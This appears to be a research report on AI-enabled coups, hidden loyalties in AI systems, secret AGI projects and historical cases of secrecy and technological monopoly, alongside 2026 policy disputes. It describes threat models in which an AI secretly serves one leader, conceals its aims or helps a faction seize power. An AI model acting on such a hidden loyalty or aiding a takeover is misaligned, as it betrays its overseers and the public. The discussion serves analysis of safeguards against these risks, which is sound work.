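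Davidson described two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on the office one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Established democracies have resisted military coups very well and executive coups less well.

Plotters can seize power without the support of most of the army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another and so side with whoever they expect to win. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it has already won. But the winners then have to govern, and Davidson says a military government in Ghana became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

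The more people a ruler needs to carry out an illegal order, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that an order takes 20 people and each would obey with a probability of 90%. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 12%. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the chance rises to 59%. Real soldiers watch one another, so they are more likely to obey together or refuse together than this calculation assumes. Still, each person the ruler can do without is one fewer who might start a refusal or warn the public.

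AI labour could also weaken citizens' control over their government in ordinary times. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable than those funded by taxes, and Forethought's three researchers expect something similar if a state gets most of its revenue from AI companies. Many governments have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents.

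### Loyalty and access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make a coup more likely.

One possibility is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Davidson doesn't expect this by default, because many people would press for military and government systems that obey the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask that military AI follow presidential orders, and Davidson thinks current American law might allow it. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do when the leader insists that a legally doubtful order is lawful. In a war or another emergency, a government might deploy the systems before anyone had settled what they should do in such cases.

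An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims, though in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to find. The danger would grow once AI systems built their successors with little human supervision, since a loyalty planted in one generation might pass to the next. The three researchers worry most about the heads of AI companies planting such loyalties.

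The remaining risk is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Many employees of an AI company can usually try its newest model, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, developers will have good reasons to let fewer people use them. A chief executive or a president might demand an exemption from these limits, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Once AI does most of the research, the company will also have less need to give human researchers access.

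Secrecy strengthens exclusive access much more than it strengthens the two kinds of loyalty. An AI's loyalties matter most after armies and ministries have put it to work, and that is hard to hide. A small group can use a powerful system for advice or research without deploying it anywhere. If outsiders don't know what the system can do, they won't prepare defences or demand a similar one for themselves. When the Forethought report appeared in April 2025, no rule required a company to tell the public what the models it used internally could do, and developers still keep some of their best models to themselves.

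In a classified government project, only people with clearance could see the system, and an employee who warned the public might go to prison. The secrecy meant to keep out foreign spies would also hinder supervision, because judges and most legislators would not know there was anything to ask about.

A coup in the leading country would make world domination, the last step of the scenario, more likely. Davidson doubts that the United States would try to outgrow its allies, but he is assuming that power inside the country stays divided. A dictator could overrule the companies and citizens who opposed the attempt, and would probably be inclined to seek domination anyway.

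### What could stop it

A coup plot at one of today's AI companies would probably leak. Davidson says that telling the whole staff about a coup and asking them to keep quiet would backfire. He wants employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and to insist on proof that nobody can tamper with a model's loyalties. The protection employees provide is strongest at the start of a takeoff and weakens as AI replaces those who would notice something wrong.

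Courts and legislatures can stop a leader only if officials act on their decisions. An AI workforce that put the leader's orders first would make a court ruling much easier to ignore. Judges and legislators would therefore have a much better chance of stopping a leader if they acted before such a workforce existed. Forethought's report recommends that legislatures develop their own technical expertise and that overseers also have access to strong AI. A determined leader might remove these safeguards, but the report argues that many people who seize power are opportunists who might never try without an easy chance.

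Rival developers offer another check. Davidson thinks two independent companies would provide much of the benefit, because each could use its AI to examine the other's for hidden loyalties. An army could also let one company's system control a robot and give the other's the power to switch it off. This check works best when the companies are about equally capable, but in this scenario one project is far ahead, so its competitors might be unable to find any hidden loyalties in its AI.

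Davidson favours training AI to obey the law rather than any individual. This is difficult in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is. He suggests that the AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised the worry that countries could become too stable. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, which an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might have crushed. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of the rule might lock in too much. Whoever controls the training could also try to remove the rule.

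The strongest practical obstacle to a coup is that the armed forces would usually have to adopt AI first. Davidson expects an automated military to contain hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of a single one. Plotters would have to build a hidden loyalty into many of these systems without being caught by contractors and security staff who are already looking for foreign spies. Davidson doesn't know whether this is possible. But the plotters might need only a small part of the force if the rest stood aside. He also thinks a leader with exclusive access to AI could use it for political strategy alone, as part of an executive coup.

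A short takeoff would leave more human soldiers in the army who could refuse an order, but it would give courts and legislatures less time to react. After a six-month takeoff, the army would still be using mostly today's equipment, and most soldiers would be human. Over three years, a frightened government might automate much of its army.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a rough judgement with no data behind it that he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will build superintelligence and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that anyone would take an egregious step, or that the technical part would work. He suggested giving two such conditions a 40% chance each, which comes to 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because either a company or a president might stage a coup.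 He considers the danger greater in countries where the leader already faces few checks, such as China and Russia.

### One project or several

Some Americans want a national project to build AGI, on the model of the Manhattan Project. Whether that would be wise depends partly on how one weighs foreign threats against domestic ones. Rose Hadshar and Davidson compared the options in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), and found that the considerations pull in different directions:

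| | One Western project | Several Western projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Only between teams in the project | More, but regulation could restrain it and companies might compete on safety |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead, but China might pool its own | The lead might be shorter, but China would have less provocation |
| Security | Fewer systems to guard and more money to do it, but a more tempting target | More systems to guard, though the government could impose strict standards |
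| Concentration of power | High, with no domestic competitor and close ties to the government | Lower, with competitors able to expose misconduct |

A longer lead could make the race with China less intense, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous point without falling behind. But a government that created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. More bureaucracy and less variety of ideas could also shorten the lead.

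Suppose that each of three companies independently has a 10% chance of having its model stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then 27%. A single project would have a lower chance of theft even if the heavier attacks on it doubled its own risk to 20%. However, thieves who robbed the national project would get the best model, rather than the third-best model they would get from the third-best company.

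It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no domestic competitor with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have little reason to sell its best systems widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would probably work more closely with the president, who could not give as much attention to each of several companies.

Good design could reduce these dangers. Many companies might adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such safeguards would be less robust than real competition, because a government could abandon them once the project was powerful. They conclude, very tentatively, that a single project would probably do more harm than good. On AXRP, Davidson added that a carefully designed one could still be safer than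 the present arrangement, which puts few limits on companies or on the government's use of their AI. He would prefer several projects under strict regulation.

The project could also be international, an option Forethought examined in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). This could keep any single head of state from having sole command, but the partners would have to agree on who gave the orders.

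A government that cared most about secrecy would be drawn to a single project, because there would be fewer buildings to guard and fewer people who knew about the work. But it would then have no competitors to check the project, at a time when outsiders could see least of what the project was doing.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can fight a private AI company for control of a model. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Both uses directly affect how much a ruler needs other people.

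Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

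Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

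The two courts were applying different laws, but Anthropic argues that their decisions conflict. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, an industry association, shares some of the concern. It warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

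Neither side got full control. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon had to give up the model to escape them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count contract terms among the safeguards that a government cannot remove on its own. The Pentagon indeed could not remove Anthropic's terms, but a government can punish a company for its terms and buy from a competitor with fewer scruples. The safeguard would be much stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same terms, or if one developer were so far ahead that the government couldn't do without it.

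The Pentagon's worry is also reasonable. A company that can change how a model behaves after the army has come to depend on it has some power over the army, and a hidden loyalty in the model would be a way to exploit that power. The same contract can protect citizens from their government while making the government depend on an unelected company.

The appeals court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's determination, by which time a six-month takeoff would have been over. Judges can issue emergency orders much faster, but a final ruling on who may control a model could easily come too late to matter.

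### Evaluators inside the companies

If the public can't see what happens inside an AI company, it could send someone in to look. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that "embedded evaluators" work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the worst dangers could come from internal use long before then, and many depend on how the company supervises its models. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it has an interest in the idea, but the argument applies directly to a scenario in which the best model is never released.

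Anthropic has begun to let evaluators in, giving six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, equipment and desks in its offices and access to internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to leave out some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, though it would prefer pooled or government funding.

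OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The White House has encouraged such steps. On 29 September it published an accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the journalist Zachary Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

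Companies that admit evaluators voluntarily can also remove them, so in November 2026 Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training, and it might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

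Congress has three serious proposals before it, which are compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, already called for independent audits and reports of serious incidents.
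- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than some moderate takeoffs.

None of them is law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its members would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

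Critics accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the November plan, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it proposed to slow. The most damaging evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

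The charge fits the October draft better than the November plan. A power to block training, or a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model, would restrict the leading company at least as much as the others. But a slowdown could still suit a leading company that wanted to stay ahead, and small companies would find compliance costs harder to bear. Since the rules can be useful and also favour the company that proposed them, Congress would do better to judge them by what they require than by who proposed them.

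Evaluators who look only for dangerous models might miss the danger posed by the people in charge of them. To guard against a coup, evaluators would also need to know who can use the strongest systems, what those people use them for, and whether a senior executive can switch off the monitoring. They would also need a safe place to report what they found. Government evaluators could restrain a chief executive, but they would do little to restrain a president they answered to.

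Rules about release have another weakness. If a regulator blocked a model's release but let the company keep using it internally, the public would be safer from misuse, but the few people with access would gain a larger advantage over everyone else.

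## Historical cases of secret programmes and technological monopolies

The closest precedent for the scenario is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The United States kept this enormous programme secret and for four years was the only country with the revolutionary weapon it produced, but it did not dominate the world. In other cases, secrecy lasted much longer than the technological lead it was meant to protect, or the lead continued even though little remained secret.

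### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). That was equal to nine days of American war spending. Only 8% went on scientific research, while about 60% went on Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where huge plants separated the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb.

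At its peak in June 1944 the project employed 125,310 people. Many soon left, so the total was far higher: Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that half a million had worked on it by the end of the war, about one American in 250. Most of them could not have betrayed the secret because they did not know it. Under a policy called compartmentalisation, managers told workers only what their own jobs required. The new towns where they lived did not appear on maps, although Oak Ridge had 75,000 inhabitants by the end of the war, according to Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*

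Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the atomic bomb. Officials at first took money from other military budgets. According to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, they asked for $800 million in 1944 under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. When the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, saw one of these legislators talking to a journalist, he told the journalist that a good American would not write about the project, and the journalist kept quiet.

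By February 1945, members of Congress were showing "growing restlessness and impatience", Under Secretary Patterson reported in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). They had heard from constituents about a vast, mysterious project and rumours of waste. The War Department had refused to let Harry Truman's Senate committee visit the site in Washington state, and one congressman, Albert Engel, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing Engel what the land, roads and housing had cost, and letting a few discreet legislators visit. Congress knew that the project existed and roughly how much it cost, but very few members knew that it was making a bomb.

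Ord writes that by early 1942, spies had told the Soviet leadership that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. American secrecy was another clue, because Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that a reactor could run on unenriched uranium and produce plutonium, which opened a route to the bomb that they had missed. In October 1945 they received a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it.

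Spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. But the Soviet Union still had to build a nuclear industry, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that its bomb took about 600,000 people. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos. By contrast, someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough computers to run it.

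Ord thinks that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. He accepts that the Soviets had unusual advantages, such as communist sympathisers in Western universities, but expects spying to remain effective. He estimates that a project could perhaps keep its secrets through a six-month takeoff, but probably not through a three-year one.

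Using the bomb also revealed the most valuable secret, which was that it worked. Governments had hesitated to spend so much on something that might prove impossible, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima. The Americans then gave away a detail by trying to hide it. They published an official account of the project three days after bombing Nagasaki, and removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can stop a reactor from working, before the second release. The Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence and noticed the omission.

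Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project from the start, but American leaders were wrong about their rival. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that the Nazis had decided against a comparable effort. The United States and Britain did surprisingly little to find out whether Germany was building a bomb.

### The atomic monopoly

In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, director of the Manhattan Project, told the secretary of war that if the United States kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). Truman, who had become president that month, expected the atomic monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

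It brought much less than he hoped, partly because the United States had so few bombs. The lower figures below come from Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly years, and the higher ones from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

| Year | Warheads, lower count | Warheads, higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
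| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Using America's atomic bombs against the Soviet Union would have been slow. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry one, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Together, the crews could prepare two a day, so 50 would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which, by one historian's account, no crew hit its target.

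The Soviet Union had 175 divisions. American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought two. In a war, they expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for a long time and then raise an army to retake Europe. They did not think atomic bombing would be enough to win.

Secrecy made the monopoly harder to use. Senator Brien McMahon, who had largely written the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The government did not publish the figures for those years until 1993 (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). It also had no settled plan for using the weapon. A 1948 draft of the National Security Council's *United States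 Policy on Atomic Warfare* called it "imprudent either to prescribe or to prohibit" particular weapons in advance.

Avey argues that the monopoly made Stalin more cautious. He withdrew his troops from Iran, gave up his demand for an occupation zone in Japan and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, but his forces did not seriously interfere with the airlift that supplied the city, even though jamming radar would have done it great harm. He lifted the blockade the next year without getting what he wanted. Avey admits that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American nuclear response when deciding what to do about Berlin. Whatever restraint the bomb produced, it did not make Stalin give up Eastern Europe or the effort to build his own bomb, which he had told his scientists after Hiroshima would "remove the great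 danger from us".

### Could the United States have dominated?

Bostrom thinks the United States might have been able to become the single dominant state by putting everything into building nuclear bombs and then threatening to destroy the industry behind any rival's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

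The small stockpile was partly a choice, and a government seeking domination could have built more bombs sooner. Figures from the official history, posted under Wellerstein's article, show the programme's annual spending falling from $939 million in 1944 to $281 million in 1946. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs. By the lower count, the United States did not have that many until 1949.

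In the discussion of Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and made more bombs while its enemy was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the bombing by taking the rest of Europe.

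The second reader's objection is convincing for 1945 and 1946, when the United States had about ten bombs at most, but less so for 1950, when it had 369 warheads by the higher count and the Soviet Union had only a few. So the best opportunity may have come after the monopoly ended, which fits Bostrom's remark that the advantage could have lasted "for some time thereafter". Even then, the Soviet army might have conquered the allies that the United States was trying to protect.

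A state with a lead in AI could face the same delay between having the technology and having enough weapons to use it.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to turn its nuclear monopoly into an international one. Under the Baruch Plan, a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and all nuclear technology, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes over nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. If the plan had worked, the agency would have been close to a singleton in this field.

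Stalin rejected the plan, because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. He would also have had to stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to approach the Soviets before anyone used the atomic bomb. He persuaded President Roosevelt in 1944, but Winston Churchill refused. Ord thinks that in hindsight an approach would have risked little, since Soviet spies already had the technology, though he is unsure how much it would have helped. Offers to share a decisive technology can fail even when sincere. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

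### Public-key cryptography

A very small group can keep a discovery secret and still gain almost nothing from it. A few people at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. James Ellis had the idea in 1970, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

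GCHQ kept its discoveries secret for more than 20 years, until 1997, but outsiders made the same discoveries independently within two to four years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their version of Williamson's method in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found Cocks's in 1977 and published it the following year.

As far as outsiders know, GCHQ made little use of public-key cryptography while it was ahead. Computers were slow, and the agency already had couriers to deliver its keys, so it needed the method less than strangers on a network later would. Public-key cryptography became important when companies built it into products that millions of people used.

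Bostrom suggests that inventions of this kind may resemble AI more closely than the atomic bomb does, because they need no new physical infrastructure. This was more plausible in 2014 than it is today, because AI now needs so many chips. Even if three people kept a training method secret for years, a rival could still have the same idea.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The best evidence that a state can hide a large programme in peacetime comes from the Soviet Union. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. At about the same time it began a major expansion of its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

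Outsiders had grounds to suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The West learned how big the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

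The programme remained largely hidden for more than 15 years, several times as long as a moderate takeoff. But secrets are easier to keep in a closed country with a controlled press than in California. The convention had no inspectors, and from outside, a weapons laboratory looked much like a vaccine laboratory. An inspector would have the same trouble telling whether a data centre was serving customers or training a superintelligence.

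The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union's secret programme probably had a long lead. The Soviet Union gained very little power from it. A weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter or intimidate anyone, and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons for that purpose. Revealing the programme would also have exposed the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. A hidden AI project would be more useful because its owner could use the AI without revealing it.

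### Britain in the Industrial Revolution

Britain tried to protect its technological lead even though it could not keep the technology secret. From 1719 it was illegal to recruit skilled British workers for jobs abroad, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery and other tools. But thousands of mechanics knew how the machines worked, and they could take that knowledge abroad without carrying anything a customs officer could seize.

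Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 without telling the authorities his trade. By the end of 1790 he had cotton-spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the design in England. William Cockerill took English wool machinery to what is now Belgium around 1799. Parliament lifted its restrictions on emigration in 1824 and its last bans on exporting machinery in 1843.

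Kokotajlo accepts that the British policy failed, but argues that secrets leak far more from a whole economy than they would from an AI project. That is fair while the project stays inside its laboratory, but once thousands of businesses use the technology, the state faces the same problem Britain did.

The bans failed, yet Britain remained the leading industrial country for much of the 19th century. A smuggled machine was of limited use without cheap coal, investors and mechanics to repair it. The lead helped Britain acquire the strongest navy and a vast empire, but Britain never had anything comparable to a decisive strategic advantage over the other great powers. By the 1890s the United States and Germany were both making more steel than Britain.

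A government can keep a monopoly more easily when there is one physical thing to guard. Bostrom gives the example of silk, which China monopolised for more than two thousand years. The penalty for revealing the techniques or exporting silkworm eggs was death. The monopoly began to break around AD 300, when a Japanese expedition captured some eggs and four young women who knew the craft.

### The Spanish conquests

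Small groups have sometimes defeated empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in 1532. Both forces had steel, horses and guns, and neither empire could strike back at Spain, as a nuclear power could against an attacker today.

A reader of Grace's discussion group offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, on the mistaken grounds that a few hundred men had won twice without reinforcements. Cortés received several hundred more Spaniards in 1520, most of them from an expedition sent to arrest him, but still lost many men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital that summer. He returned with tens of thousands of local allies, mainly Tlaxcalans, after smallpox had killed a large part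 of the city's population, including an emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

Other readers therefore doubted that Spanish technology had been decisive. Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take over would find local allies too. Its victory might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a reasonable point, and it applies equally to a state, which could promise to share its technology with countries that helped it against their neighbours. Many of Spain's allies expected to gain from the conquest but ended up under Spanish rule. The Spanish had hidden their plans for these allies, if they had any, more than they hid their weapons.

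Without smallpox or allies, Cortés might have failed. The smallpox was luck, and an AI project could not count on anything like it. A state could release a disease deliberately, but that would be a different kind of advantage.

Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for nearly 300 years, so in these cases a technological lead did become lasting dominance. But the men who led the conquests lost control. The Spanish crown appointed a viceroy to govern each territory within about 15 years of its conquest, and rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro, the conqueror of Peru, in 1541.

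### How far behind the second country was

Bostrom lists six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important and estimates how long the second country took to match the first:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
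| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Several separately aimed warheads on one missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Some of these lags depend on which event one counts. The lag of 36 months fits the first true Soviet fusion bomb, in 1955, rather than the 1953 test, which got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States did, so the dates in the missile row seem to be for missiles ready for use.

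Each lag was either at most four months or at least three years. The three short lags were all in launching large rockets, which both countries were already developing. If an AI race resembled those, the runner-up would begin a one-year takeoff well before the leader had finished. If it resembled the race for the fission bomb, the leader would finish about three years before the runner-up began.

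A short lag might still be enough. Bostrom imagines a takeoff in which AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, where it does most of the work of improving itself, and then only three months to reach superintelligence. A leader more than three months ahead would finish before its rival reached the crossover. Five of the six historical lags are longer than three months, two of them by only a month. If the crossover came after six months instead of nine, only three of the lags would be long enough.

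A long Soviet lag in one technology did not give the United States lasting superiority. Norris writes that American planners repeatedly expected the next advance, such as the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads or more accurate missiles, to make the country secure, and that the Soviet Union eventually matched each one. Bostrom suggests that a follower who falls far enough behind may no longer be able to copy the leader, like a cyclist who drops too far back to shelter from the wind. The superpowers were never far enough apart to test this.

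### A small and biased sample

These cases are few, and we know about them only because somebody revealed them. If GCHQ had said nothing in 1997, historians would still give outside researchers all the credit for public-key cryptography. Programmes that remain secret are missing from the record, which probably makes secrecy look harder to maintain than it is.

Choosing famous conquests as examples makes small forces look stronger than they were. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons as Cortés had used, and four survived.

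The Manhattan Project also took place during a world war, when newspapers accepted censorship and Congress accepted being told very little. Ord warns against using the project as a guide to later technologies, which companies may develop in peacetime and which are not simply weapons.

Above all, none of these technologies rapidly sped up its own development. Owning an atomic bomb did not help the United States design the next one, and its programme shrank in the first year of the monopoly. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools, but those improvements took decades to build up. An AI that did AI research could widen its owner's lead within months. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, but that might not be long enough to catch up with a rival whose AI was improving itself.

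## Evidence on whether a large AI project can be kept secret today

In 1944 the American government could use wartime censorship to hide 125,000 workers and keep their towns off maps. A secret AI project today would need far fewer people, but it would need chips that only a handful of companies can make, somewhere to run them and a lot of electricity. Its rivals could look for all of these with satellite images and sales records.

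### Chips, power, money and staff

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of it is for AI, but it is more than 15 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Companies have to explain such spending to their investors, but a government could put it in a secret budget, as American officials did with the atomic bomb. A government could therefore probably hide the money more easily than the things it bought.

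Large AI data centres are conspicuous. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, the power used by 250,000 households. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year. Epoch AI now publishes the locations of 96 of the largest sites, which appear on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). New sites also draw local attention, since 71% of American adults told Gallup in March 2026 that they opposed building AI data centres in their area.

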